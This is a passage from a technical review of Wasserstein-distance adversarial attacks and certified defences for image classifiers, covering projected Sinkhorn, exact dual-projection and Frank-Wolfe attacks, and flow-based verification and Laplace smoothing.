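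1. The row update rescales every row of the plan so that pixel $i$ sends out exactly the mass it started with:
$$\alpha_i=\log x_i-\log\sum_j e^{\beta_j-\psi C_{ij}-1}.$$

2. The column update makes the mass that arrives at pixel $j$ agree with the new image's value there. In the classical Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table, the column totals are known in advance. Here they depend on the unknown image $z$, so the update has to solve an equation for each pixel:
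$$\beta_j=\lambda w_j-W\Big(\lambda e^{\lambda w_j}\sum_i e^{\alpha_i-\psi C_{ij}-1}\Big).$$
$W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $u\mapsto ue^u$.

3. The budget update is a step of Newton's method on $\psi$:
$$\psi\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \psi+\frac{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}-\epsilon}{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}^2}\right).$$
If the plan costs more than $\epsilon$, the price of distance goes up and the next plan moves less. If the plan costs less, the price falls, though never below zero.

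When the variables stop changing, the formula $z_j=w_j-\beta_j/\lambda$ gives the projected image, and PGD takes its next step from there.

Each round still processes every entry of the plan, which takes on the order of $n^2$ operations. Wong and colleagues therefore let mass move only within a $k\times k$ window around each pixel, which reduces this to $O(nk^2)$. With their 5-by-5 window, the plan for an MNIST digit shrinks from 614,656 entries to at most 19,600. The window can only weaken the attack, because any image the attacker can reach with it is also reachable without it, at the same or a smaller Wasserstein distance.

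### The 2019 results

With this attack, Wong and colleagues cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. The attack was less effective on MNIST, where it succeeded on about half of the digits at a radius of 0.5. They also used the attack for adversarial training, and the resulting CIFAR-10 model kept 76% accuracy at a radius of 0.1.

The 3% figure was sound evidence that the ordinary network is fragile, and if anything it overstated the network's robustness. The 76% figure was reliable only if the attack used to measure it was strong, and within about a year two groups had shown that the attack was weak.

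### A budget mostly unspent

Hu and colleagues found that the 2019 attack often moved images less than half the allowed distance. Wu and colleagues measured the distance moved with an exact linear-programming solver. On 100 MNIST digits with an allowed distance of 0.5, the average perturbed image was only 0.11 from its original.

They traced the problem to the projection by testing it on a case with a known answer. They generated two random 20-by-20 images 0.797 apart and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection from outside a ball ends on its surface, so the result should have been 0.5 from the center. Projected Sinkhorn returned images at distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the strength of the entropy term. With a radius of 1.0, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm moved it to a distance between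 0.356 and 0.555. Weakening the entropy term reduced the error but required more iterations, and weakening it too far made the calculation fail numerically.

The algorithm uses up the budget because it limits the cost of its own plan, which moves more mass than the change in the image requires. Suppose two neighbouring pixels hold the same mass, and the plan sends 0.2 one way and 0.1 back. The plan costs 0.3, but the image changes by only 0.1. The entropy term favours such exchanges. If every pixel of a uniformly grey image gives 5% of its mass in equal shares to the other 24 pixels of its window, the image does not change, but the plan costs about 0.098 (ignoring the borders), which is nearly all of a budget of 0.1.

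These exchanges also produce the edge-tracing outlines in Wong and colleagues' perturbations. Wu and colleagues reproduced them in their own attack by raising the entropy weight from 0.001 to 10.

The wasted budget also weakens PGD when its steps are small. After a small gradient step, $w$ is close to $x$, so the squared-distance term in the objective is tiny and the entropy term dominates. The projection then pulls the image back towards the original. Wu and colleagues found that with small steps, the attack stayed near the centre of the ball and barely lowered the network's accuracy, however many steps it took. It made progress only with very large steps, which also made it unstable.

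### Larger steps and a different direction

Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about step size by experiment. The 2019 attack changed each pixel's brightness by a fixed 0.1 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a thousandth of the total mass of a digit whose pixel values add up to 100. Hu and colleagues instead defined the step as a share of the total mass and set it to 6%.

They also changed its direction. The 2019 attack used only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, as is usual for L-infinity. Hu and colleagues used the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry matched the old step. The sign throws away information that a mass-moving attack needs. If two neighbouring pixels have gradients of 0.1 and 5, the attacker gains by moving brightness from the first to the second. But both signs are positive, so a sign step raises both pixels equally and gives the projection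 no reason to move anything between them. (Hu and colleagues do not argue this. They point to the record of sign steps in Lp attacks, where these are known to be the weaker choice.)

The table shows how each change affected the MNIST model that Wong and colleagues adversarially trained. The entries are percentages of digits still classified correctly, and the radii are the published figures divided by 784.

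| Attack | Radius 0.13 | Radius 0.26 | Radius 0.64 | Radius 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, as in 2019 | 94 | 91 | 83 | 71 |
| With larger steps | 88 | 69 | 12 | 0 |
| With larger steps and the L2 direction | 39 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Both changes strengthen the attack, and at small radii the change in direction matters more. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model also lost accuracy. At a scaled radius of 100, its accuracy was 82% under the 2019 attack, 55% with larger steps and 20% with both changes. If the three colour channels have equal mass, that radius is between about 0.01 and 0.03 in whole-image units, depending on whether the pixel count includes the channels. Even the upper figure is well below the 0.1 at which the model was supposed to keep 76% accuracy.

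Larger steps strengthen the attack only up to a point. On the MNIST model that Hu and colleagues trained themselves, increasing the step size from 2% to 6% of the mass lowered accuracy at a radius of about 0.51 from 49% to 41%, but a step size of 8% did no better. Beyond 8%, the Sinkhorn iterations had numerical problems.

### Why clamping can leave the Wasserstein ball

Clamping, a shortcut from the Lp literature, is no longer harmless once an attack uses its whole budget. The 2019 attack clamped the image after each projection, clipping every value above 1 to 1 and so removing mass. When the attacker normalises the clamped image again, every other pixel's share of the total goes up. In effect, the lost mass is spread across the image, possibly far from where it was.

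Suppose a row of five pixels has values 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.8, which add up to 2.4. An attacker moves 0.4 from the first pixel to the second, giving 0.4, 1.2, 0, 0 and 0.8. The normalised distance is 0.4/2.4, or 0.167. Clamping then lowers the second pixel to 1 and the total to 2.2. Normalising the original and clamped images and comparing their running totals gives a distance of 0.242. The last pixel's value hasn't changed, but its share of the mass has risen from 33% to 36%, and in W1 this is equivalent to moving mass from the other end of the row. If the budget was 0.167, the clamped image exceeds it by 45%.

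Something similar happens with real images. When Hu and colleagues combined their stronger steps with the original projection and clamping, the images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases. The 2019 attack mostly avoided this problem because it left much of its budget unused. Levine and Feizi clamped the same way when they attacked their smoothed classifier.

Hu and colleagues removed the need for clamping by building the limit into the projection. On a normalised image, a fully white pixel has the value $r=1/\|x\|_1$, so they required $z_j\le r$ for every pixel. This adds one more dual variable per pixel:

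$$\phi_j=\max\big(0,\ \lambda(w_j-r)-\beta_j\big),\qquad z_j=w_j-(\beta_j+\phi_j)/\lambda.$$

As long as a pixel stays below the limit, $\phi_j$ is zero and nothing changes. If the pixel would go above it, $\phi_j$ takes the value that gives $z_j=r$, and the column update then makes the plan deliver exactly that much mass. The surplus stays where it was or goes to other pixels, so no mass is lost. A result is accepted only if its transport cost is within 1% of the budget and its total mass is within 0.01 of 1.

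This constrained Sinkhorn projection more than doubled the running time on the MNIST test set, from 34 to 78 minutes. Starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous PGD step cut it to 38 minutes. The constraint made the attack valid but no stronger. The average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network rose from 0.443 to 0.460 with the new projection, and fell to 0.135 only with the new steps.

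### Optimising the transport plan directly

Wu and colleagues avoided the difficult projection altogether. Instead of searching for an image and then a plan that produces it, they search over plans and read off the image by adding up the columns. The attack becomes

$$\max_{\Pi\ge0}\ L\Big(\sum_i\Pi_{i\cdot},\,y\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\delta,$$

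where $\Pi_{i\cdot}$ is row $i$ of the plan and $\delta$ is $\epsilon$ times the image's total brightness. Every image in the Wasserstein ball has a plan that satisfies these conditions, so the attacker gives up nothing. The gradient is also easy to get. Sending a little more mass from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ brightens pixel $j$, so entry $(i,j)$ of the gradient is simply the ordinary image gradient at $j$.

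Without the condition on column totals, the projection is tractable because each row has its own condition and only the budget ties the rows together. Wu and colleagues penalize distance with a multiplier $\psi$, as in projected Sinkhorn, and for any fixed $\psi$ they can project each row exactly by sorting its entries.

For example, suppose a pixel has a mass of 0.5, and after the gradient step its row has 0.5 for staying put, 0.3 for moving to the right-hand neighbour and 0.1 for moving to the left-hand one. The entries must add up to 0.5 and none may be negative. To find the nearest such row, the attacker subtracts the same amount from every entry and replaces negative results with zero. Here the amount is 0.15, which leaves 0.35, 0.15 and 0, so the total transport is 0.15. If the budget is only 0.1, the attacker first subtracts a penalty of 0.1 from both neighbours, which gives 0.5, 0.2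 and 0. The amount to subtract from every entry is then 0.1, which leaves 0.4, 0.1 and 0 and meets the budget exactly. In a real attack, one penalty applies to all the rows, and the algorithm finds it by bisection. It tries the midpoint of a range of penalties, then keeps the upper half of the range if the plan exceeds the budget and the lower half if it does not. This usually takes 15 rounds.

This method, which they call dual projection, has no entropy term and is exact up to rounding. It also produces many exact zeros, like the left-hand neighbour in the example, so its perturbations are sparse.

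The second attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. Each step approximates the loss as a linear function of the plan, finds the allowed plan that is best for that function, and moves part of the way towards it. The result is always allowed because any mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed.

Finding the best plan for a linear loss can be numerically unstable, even though it looks easier than projecting. For a fixed penalty on moving mass, each pixel should send everything to its single best destination. In an example from Wu and colleagues, all the mass starts on one of two pixels and the budget lets half of it move. At the right penalty, staying and moving are equally good, so the penalty doesn't determine how much to send, and a tiny rounding error can send all of it and break the budget. They fixed this with a small entropy term, which splits each pixel's mass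 smoothly between destinations. Unlike in projected Sinkhorn, the number of iterations does not grow as the term shrinks, so they could keep it very small.

### How much stronger the exact attacks are

Wu and colleagues ran all three attacks on ordinary networks, namely the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models that Wong and colleagues had used and a standard ImageNet network, ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in percent. For projected Sinkhorn, it shows both the entropy setting from 2019 and the strongest setting that ran without numerical failure. ImageNet has no 2019 setting because Wong and colleagues had not attacked it.

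| Dataset and radius | No attack | Projected Sinkhorn, 2019 setting | Projected Sinkhorn, strongest setting | Dual projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9 | 78.0 | 58.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 98.9 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 94.8 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
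| ImageNet, 0.001 | 72.0 | n/a | 61.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 72.0 | n/a | 38.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

On CIFAR-10, dual projection at a radius of 0.005 is about as effective as the 2019 attack at a radius of 0.1, which is 20 times larger.

The ImageNet figures come from the first 100 validation images, so each image counts for one percentage point. The two-point difference between 9% and 7% therefore means little, but the one between 7% and 38.1% is much too large to be due to sampling. These were the first successful Wasserstein attacks on ImageNet.

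If anything, the comparison favors projected Sinkhorn. The exact attacks also tend to push pixels above white, in one batch of MNIST digits to as much as four times the maximum. Wu and colleagues correct this at the end with a further projection that limits how much mass each pixel may receive, which weakens the attacks. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, dual projection leaves 42.6% accuracy before the correction and 63.4% after it. They had no efficient way to correct the images from projected Sinkhorn, so they left them uncorrected, and it was still much weaker than the exact attacks.

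The exact attacks are also faster. On an NVIDIA P100 graphics card, one round of dual projection was five to seven times faster than one round of projected Sinkhorn on the two smaller datasets and about twice as fast on ImageNet. Frank-Wolfe was another two to three times faster. Projected Sinkhorn is slower partly because it computes the Lambert function, which took a quarter to a third of its running time. On an RTX 2080 Ti, however, dual projection was slightly slower than projected Sinkhorn on ImageNet.

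### Retrained defenses

Adversarial training can prepare a network only for changes that the training attack finds. Wu and colleagues tested the models that Wong and colleagues had trained with projected Sinkhorn, and trained their own models with Frank-Wolfe. In the next table, "strongest attack" means the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks. The small and large radii are 0.1 and 0.5 for MNIST, and 0.001 and 0.005 for CIFAR-10. The projected Sinkhorn column uses the 2019 setting.

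| Model | No attack | Projected Sinkhorn, large radius | Strongest attack, small radius | Strongest attack, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.9 | 40.1 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, trained with projected Sinkhorn | 97.3 | 86.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MNIST, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 95.8 | 90.5 | 92.5 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8 | 85.7 | 30.3 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with projected Sinkhorn | 81.7 | 81.5 | 72.4 | 41.2 |
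| CIFAR-10, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 82.6 | 81.8 | 76.8 | 56.8 |

The MNIST model from 2019 is the worst case. It looks far more robust than the ordinary network against the attack it trained on, but the training made it much more fragile. Against an exact attack at a radius of 0.1, it classifies 1.1% of digits correctly, compared with 63.4% for the ordinary network. The CIFAR-10 model did gain some real robustness, but its accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.005 is far below 76% at 0.1.

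The 1.1% accuracy left by dual projection can be roughly compared with the result of Hu and colleagues, whose attack left 39% at a radius of 0.13 on what appears to be the same MNIST model. Dual projection was much more effective, even at a smaller radius. This makes sense, because Hu and colleagues kept the entropy term and compensated for it with larger steps.

Training with Frank-Wolfe is clearly better, but it can fail at larger radii. Wu and colleagues trained the MNIST model at a radius of 0.3, and training collapsed when they tried 0.4 or 0.5.

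Hu and colleagues increased the radius gradually when they trained their own two models. The MNIST model kept 81% accuracy at a radius of 0.13. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to believe, because accuracy fell from 52% to 43% as the scaled radius went from 100 to 200, then stayed at 43% up to 1,600. A larger ball contains every image in the smaller one and many more, and the same attack had reduced the 2019 model's accuracy to 0% at a scaled radius of 1,000. It is more likely that the attack got stuck than that the network withstood everything in a ball eight times as wide. The 43% is best read as a loose upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack, and a test with dual projection would probably lower it.

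### Attacks since 2021

Most of the later work has changed the problem instead of improving the attack. Subramanyam, in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, drops the requirement that the two images have equal mass and instead penalizes creating or destroying brightness. This attack lowers the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.8% to 0%, and that of a network for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 61.6% to 3.35%. It also lowers the accuracy of Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the one with the suspicious plateau, to 0%. It takes 3.2 minutes on the MNIST test set, compared with 43 minutes for Hu and colleagues' attack on the same hardware.

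None of this shows that it is a stronger attack under the original threat model. An attacker who may change the total brightness has options that the repaired definition rules out, and Subramanyam notes that the distances are not comparable with those in the earlier papers. The derivation also appears to contain a sign error, because the formula for updating the image adds a term that should be subtracted according to the derivative printed just above it. The experiments may still accurately record what the code does, but the algorithm as printed does not solve the stated problem.

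Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, stay closer to the original model. They build on Levine and Feizi's description of transport as flows between neighbouring pixels and report a projected-gradient attack that needs much less computation than its predecessors. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) extends projection onto a Wasserstein ball from images to time series.

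Other papers with similar names study different attacks. *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2025) adapts projected Sinkhorn to a budget averaged over a whole dataset. The method fixes the row totals of each transport plan but lets the column totals follow the gradient. It needed smaller changes than a one-step sign attack to fool linear classifiers that separate two MNIST digits, such as 3 and 8. The result that links these plans to the attack problem assumes that every move costs 2, regardless of distance. Under that assumption, the Wasserstein distance is the L1 norm and doesn't depend on the geometry of the image.

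*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) also limits the average change over a dataset, which makes the projection much easier. Its experiments pair each image with its own altered version, and the projection shrinks all the changes by one common factor, without using a transport plan between pixels.

Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) return to Lp norms in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, comparing several Frank-Wolfe variants under L1, L2 and L-infinity limits but not under a Wasserstein limit. In an L1 ball, each Frank-Wolfe step puts the entire budget on the pixel with the largest gradient. On a CIFAR-10 network, the L1 attack changed fewer than three values per image on average, and at the largest budget it lowered accuracy only from 94.4% to 92.1%. The plain method did about as well as the more elaborate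 variants. The 2020 results of Wu and colleagues are still the benchmark for testing defenses against attacks on individual images with a W1 budget.

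## Representing image changes as flows between neighbouring pixels

Wong and colleagues introduced the Wasserstein threat model and also looked for a way to certify networks against it. They concluded that existing methods would not work, because most depend on tracking an interval for each pixel.

A verifier of this kind starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within the attacker's allowed set. From these it computes bounds on the input to each unit, layer by layer, up to the scores. It needs these bounds because most networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. If a unit's input is always positive, the verifier can treat the unit as linear. If the input could be either negative or positive, the verifier has to allow for both cases, and its estimates get looser.

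In a digit whose pixel values add up to 100, a radius of 0.01 lets an attacker move the full value of any one pixel to a neighbouring pixel. The interval for every pixel of the digit therefore extends down to black. The attacker can empty only one white pixel, but the intervals don't include this limit, so together they allow an image in which every pixel is black. The verifier would then have to prove that the network still classifies a black image as a 7.

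Wong and colleagues write that the intervals become vacuous immediately, which slightly overstates the problem for very small radii. At a radius of 0.001, no pixel of the same digit can change by more than 0.1, so a proof for L-infinity changes of up to 0.1 also covers that Wasserstein radius. The MNIST network they tested came with such proofs, but their CIFAR-10 network had proofs only for changes of up to 2/255. For a photograph whose values add up to 1,500, that corresponds to a Wasserstein radius of about 0.000005.

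They left open whether anyone could build an efficient certificate without interval bounds. Later that year, Levine and Feizi found one by describing images in different coordinates, in which W1 has a much simpler form.

### Local flow plans

A local flow plan has one signed number for each pair of adjacent pixels, giving the net mass that passes between them. In an image with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, $\delta^{\text{horiz}}_{i,j}$ is the mass that pixel $(i,j)$ sends to its right-hand neighbour, and $\delta^{\text{vert}}_{i,j}$ is the mass that it sends to the pixel below. A negative number means that mass moves left or up. To apply the plan to an image $x$, compute

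$$\Delta(x,\delta)_{i,j}=x_{i,j}+\delta^{\text{vert}}_{i-1,j}-\delta^{\text{vert}}_{i,j}+\delta^{\text{horiz}}_{i,j-1}-\delta^{\text{horiz}}_{i,j}.$$

Each pixel gains the flow from the pixels above and to its left, and loses the flow to the pixels below and to its right. No flow crosses the image's border.

Each flow is added to one pixel and subtracted from another, so the total mass stays the same. Applying one plan and then a second gives the same image as applying their sum. However, the definition allows a pixel to send more mass than it holds. If a pixel with a mass of 0.2 sends out 0.3, its mass becomes −0.1, and the result is not a valid image.

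The size of a flow plan is its L1 norm. Levine and Feizi's central lemma is that

$$W_1(x,x')=\min_{\delta:\ x'=\Delta(x,\delta)}\|\delta\|_1,$$

where W1 uses the L1 ground distance. In other words, the Wasserstein distance between two images is the size of the smallest flow plan that turns one into the other.

The lemma rests on a result that Ling and Okada proved in 2007 in *An Efficient Earth Mover's Distance Algorithm for Robust Histogram Comparison*. They wanted to compare histograms faster when matching images, and a full transport plan has too many entries. Their proof shows that flows between neighbours can reproduce the effect of any transport plan at the same cost, and that they can never do so at a lower cost than the best plan.

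A transport plan can be turned into flows between neighbouring pixels. Mass that stays in place has no transport cost and can be dropped. Each remaining shipment becomes a chain of single-pixel steps, first along the row and then along the column. Moving a mass of 0.1 to a pixel two places to the right and one place down has a transport cost of 0.3, the same total as three single-pixel steps that each carry 0.1.

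Flows between neighbouring pixels can also be converted into a transport plan. If a pixel receives 0.1 units of mass from the left and sends 0.1 downwards, one direct shipment of 0.1 can replace the two flows. The direct distance is never longer than the detour, so the total of mass times distance does not rise. Repeating this until every pixel either only sends or only receives, then putting back the mass that never moved, gives a valid transport plan whose total is no higher than that of the original flows.

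Ling and Okada used a separate non-negative number for each direction. Levine and Feizi replaced each pair with its net value. If 0.3 goes right and 0.1 comes back, the net flow is 0.2 and the cost falls from 0.4 to 0.2, without any effect on the image. This halves the number of variables. It also makes every list of real numbers a flow plan, which is what later allows them to add random noise to the flows. (Their printed proof contains a sign slip, because one equation gives the flows the opposite direction from the definition. Reversing every flow does not change the L1 norm, so the lemma still holds.)

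### One row of pixels

In a single row, there is only one flow plan between any two images. The definition reduces to $x'_i=x_i+\delta_{i-1}-\delta_i$, with $\delta_0=0$. If you add up these equations for the first $i$ pixels, all the flows cancel except the last one, which leaves

$$\delta_i=\sum_{j\le i}x_j-\sum_{j\le i}x'_j.$$

Each flow is the difference between two running totals, and adding up their sizes gives the running-total formula for W1.

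For example, suppose a row changes from 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1. The running totals are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 before and 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 after. Subtracting the new totals from the old gives flows of 0.2, −0.1 and 0. This means 0.2 moves right from the first pixel, 0.1 moves left from the third, and nothing moves between the third and the fourth, so W1 is 0.3.

Because the flow plan is unique, each image can be described by the flow plan that produces it from a fixed reference image, such as one with all its mass on the first pixel. With these flows as coordinates, the two images in the example become (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The L1 distance between these points is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3, which again equals W1. For rows of pixels, the Wasserstein threat model is therefore an L1 threat model in flow coordinates, and any certificate for L1 changes in those coordinates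 also covers Wasserstein changes.

### Loops in two dimensions

A two-dimensional image loses this uniqueness because mass can take different routes. The smallest case has two rows and two columns. Suppose that all the mass starts in the top-left pixel and half of it has to reach the bottom-right one. Let $a$ be the amount that goes right and then down. The other $0.5-a$ goes down and then right, and every route has two steps, so the cost is

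$$2|a|+2|0.5-a|.$$

For any $a$ between 0 and 0.5, this equals 1. Infinitely many plans achieve this minimum, and they all produce the same image. Outside that range the total is higher. At $a=0.7$ it is 1.8, because 0.2 of the mass travels to the far corner and returns by the other route.

The plans differ only by a circulation, a flow around a closed loop. If every pixel on the loop passes an extra 0.1 clockwise to the next one, each gains and loses 0.1, so the image does not change.

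In this example W1 is 1 with the L1 ground distance and about 0.71 with the L2 one, so they differ by the full factor of $\sqrt2$. Levine and Feizi's division by $\sqrt2$ is therefore necessary for diagonal moves, but it makes the certified radius smaller than it needs to be when an attacker moves mass only along rows and columns. Allowing flows between diagonal neighbours, each weighted by $\sqrt2$, would reduce the worst gap to about 8% but nearly double the number of flows. Levine and Feizi do not try this.

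On MNIST, there are 28 × 27 = 756 horizontal pairs of neighbours and as many vertical ones, so a flow plan has 1,512 numbers. An image has 784 pixel values, but they must add up to 1, so only 783 are free. The remaining 27 × 27 = 729 dimensions are circulations, one for each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Across its three channels, a CIFAR-10 image has 5,952 flows, 3,069 free pixel values (each channel keeps its own total) and 2,883 independent circulations.

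Nearly half of the flow space is therefore redundant. Ling and Okada show that there is always an optimal plan without closed loops, which on MNIST has at most 783 non-zero flows. Their algorithm searches only among such plans.

### A quotient, not an embedding

Let $K$ be the set of all circulations. If $\delta$ is any flow plan from $x$ to $x'$, every other one has the form $\delta+c$ with $c$ in $K$, so the lemma becomes

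$$W_1(x,x')=\min_{c\in K}\|\delta+c\|_1.$$

A distance of this form is called a quotient of the L1 norm. With a fixed reference image, each image corresponds to a flat sheet of flow plans. These sheets are parallel, and W1 between two images is the L1 distance between their sheets. The shortest distance to the second sheet is the same from every point on the first.

To certify an image's label, it is enough to choose any flow plan that represents the image and prove that no change to the flows of total size up to $\rho$ alters the label. Every image within a Wasserstein distance of $\rho$ has at least one flow plan within $\rho$ of the chosen one, so it must receive the same label. Its other flow plans may lie much farther away, but they all produce the same image, so the classifier gives them the same label.

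An embedding would be a stronger result. It would assign each image a single point so that the L1 distance between any two points equals the W1 distance between their images, as in the one-row case. A quotient is much easier to find, because any norm whose unit ball has finitely many corners is a quotient of an L1 norm, with one coordinate for each pair of opposite corners. For L-infinity on 784 pixels, the unit ball has $2^{784}$ corners, so the L1 space would need $2^{783}$ coordinates. W1 is unusual because it needs only 1,512.

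No embedding into L1 preserves Wasserstein distances between two-dimensional images well at every image size. An embedding's distortion measures how much it changes distances. A distortion of 2 means that, after rescaling, every L1 distance is between one and two times the true distance. Naor and Schechtman, in *Planar Earthmover is not in $L_1$*, proved that for images on an $n$-by-$n$ grid the distortion is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log n}$, so it grows without limit as $n$ increases. They also used the Fourier transform to build an embedding whose distortion is at most a constant times $\log n$.

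The gap between the two bounds remained open for almost two decades. Gartland and Ostrovskii (2026), in *Lower Estimates for $L_1$-Distortion of Transportation Cost Spaces*, closed it by raising the lower bound to a constant times $\log n$. In *$L_1$-Distortion of Earth Mover Distances and Transportation Cost Spaces* (2026), Gartland, Ostrovskii and colleagues extended the result to grids of every dimension from two upwards. Rows of pixels and trees, which have no loops, embed exactly. A single ring has a loop, but its distortion stays bounded however long the ring is.

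These theorems describe how distortion grows with grid size, but they don't establish how large it is at the sizes used in practice. Gartland and Ostrovskii's explicit lower bound for a grid with $2^k+1$ pixels on each side is $(k-1)/5760$. Distortion is always at least 1, so the bound is trivial unless $k$ exceeds 5,761. An MNIST image is between the grid sizes for $k=4$ and $k=5$.

Even a perfect embedding would be awkward to use for smoothing. It maps images to points, and a point with noise added would usually not correspond to any image, so the classifier would have no input. Flow plans are mapped in the other direction, and every plan produces an array of pixel values, though some of the values may be negative.

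### Verifying a network through its flows

The flow representation also works without noise. Wegel and colleagues use it to verify an ordinary network directly, by making flows the network's input. They fix a reference image $R$ and write every image as $R+A\delta$, where $A$ is a matrix with one column per flow. Each column has a −1 for the pixel that sends mass and a +1 for the pixel that receives it. If the first layer of the network computes $Wx+b$, then in terms of flows it computes

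$$(WA)\,\delta+(WR+b).$$

This is an ordinary first layer with new weights and biases, and the rest of the network stays the same. An existing verifier for L1 balls can then run on the network without modification, and any radius it proves for the flows is also a Wasserstein radius for the image.

Flows avoid the interval problem because the new weight for each flow is the difference between the old weights of the two pixels it connects. With a budget of $\rho$, the input to a first-layer unit can therefore change by at most $\rho$ times the largest difference between neighbouring weights. Pixel intervals give a bound of $\rho$ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. If a unit has 784 weights, each equal to 0.1 or −0.1, the pixel intervals allow its input to change by about 78$\rho$, and the flows by at most 0.2$\rho$. The verifier still uses intervals for the units inside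 the network, but it no longer starts from a set that allows every pixel to change by the whole budget at once.

Some of the changes that this method guards against are impossible, because they would leave a pixel with negative mass. For a linear classifier, the certified radius in flow space is the lead of the correct label divided by the largest effect that one unit of flow can have on that lead. If the lead is 0.3 and the largest effect is 20, the radius is 0.015, and the worst change sends 0.015 of the mass across a single boundary between two pixels. But in the digit whose values add up to 100, no pixel holds more than 0.01 of the mass, so this change would leave a pixel with negative mass.

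Wegel and colleagues can exclude such cases by adding the condition $R+A\delta\ge0$. The region is then an L1 ball with parts cut away, which takes more computation to verify. In their example with a linear classifier, the condition increased the certified radius by a factor of about 1.6. With a complete verifier, which finds a proof whenever one exists, the condition would give the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

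Their more limited experiments used FROWN, an incomplete verifier, on a three-layer fully connected network and 100 MNIST images. They tried six reference images: two of random noise, two with all the mass on one pixel, and two MNIST digits. The average radius hardly depended on the reference, but the radius for an individual image often did, so they kept the largest of the six radii for each image.

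That dependence is puzzling, because the reference should cancel out. If $\delta^x$ is the flow plan for an image $x$ and $\eta$ is a change to it, the first layer computes

$$W\big(R+A(\delta^x+\eta)\big)+b=Wx+b+WA\eta,$$

which does not contain $R$. The differences probably come from something else, such as rounding, inexact flow plans or randomness in the verifier's search. If all six radii are sound, keeping the largest is legitimate. It is still not good evidence that the reference image matters.

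Wegel and colleagues found that these best-of-six radii were about four times as large as those of a smoothed classifier from Levine and Feizi whose base classifier had a similar accuracy, around 98%. Wegel's group does not mention adjusting for ground distance, and Levine and Feizi's published radii include the division by $\sqrt2$. If the comparison used the published radii directly, the ratio is closer to 2.8 when both sets of radii use the same ground distance.

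The result is encouraging for small networks. The guarantee covers the original network, not a smoothed version of it, and does not depend on random sampling. However, Wegel and colleagues do not claim that their guarantees are better in general. FROWN works poorly on deep networks, a limitation that smoothing does not share. Wegel and colleagues also use greyscale images throughout and say only that the results partly carry over to colour. A test on 100 digits with a three-layer network does not show whether the method would certify useful radii for the much deeper networks used on CIFAR-10.

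### A fast attack in flow space

Wegel and colleagues also use flows in an attack, which converts the image to a flow plan and takes a gradient step on the flows to reduce the correct label's score relative to the highest-scoring other label. It then projects the result onto the flow plans that stay within the budget and leave no pixel negative. On MNIST this projection has 1,512 unknowns, few enough for a standard convex solver, and it needs neither a full transport plan nor Sinkhorn iterations.

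With both attacks limited to 30 iterations, the attack of Wegel and colleagues used about 160 times less computation per image than that of Wong and colleagues, but its perturbations were about 1.2 times larger. Wegel and colleagues describe these as first experiments and say they have not yet evaluated the attack thoroughly.

The flow attack is much faster than projected Sinkhorn, but projected Sinkhorn is a weak baseline. The limit of 30 iterations is also low, since Wong and colleagues allowed up to 200 on MNIST. Like projected Sinkhorn, the flow attack may not use its full budget, because it limits the size of the flow plan, which exceeds the Wasserstein distance whenever a smaller plan would produce the same image. The attack is therefore not a demanding test of a defense. Its speed would be more useful in adversarial training, where an attack has to run on every training image, but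 Wegel and colleagues did not try that.

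## The certificate from Laplace noise on flows

Levine and Feizi adapt randomized smoothing to flow space. They add Laplace noise to every local flow, instead of Gaussian noise to every pixel as Cohen and colleagues do, and take a vote of the base classifier's predictions on the resulting images. W1 is the L1 norm of the smallest flow plan between two images, so a known theorem about Laplace noise and L1 distance, applied to flow plans, gives their certificate.

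### Laplace noise and L1 distance

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its density at $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|t|/b},$$

and its standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt2\,b$. If the centre moves from 0 to $a$, the exponent changes from $-|t|/b$ to $-|t-a|/b$. The numbers $|t|$ and $|t-a|$ never differ by more than $|a|$, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most $e^{|a|/b}$. Gaussian noise has no such limit, because the ratio between the old and new densities grows without bound in the tails.

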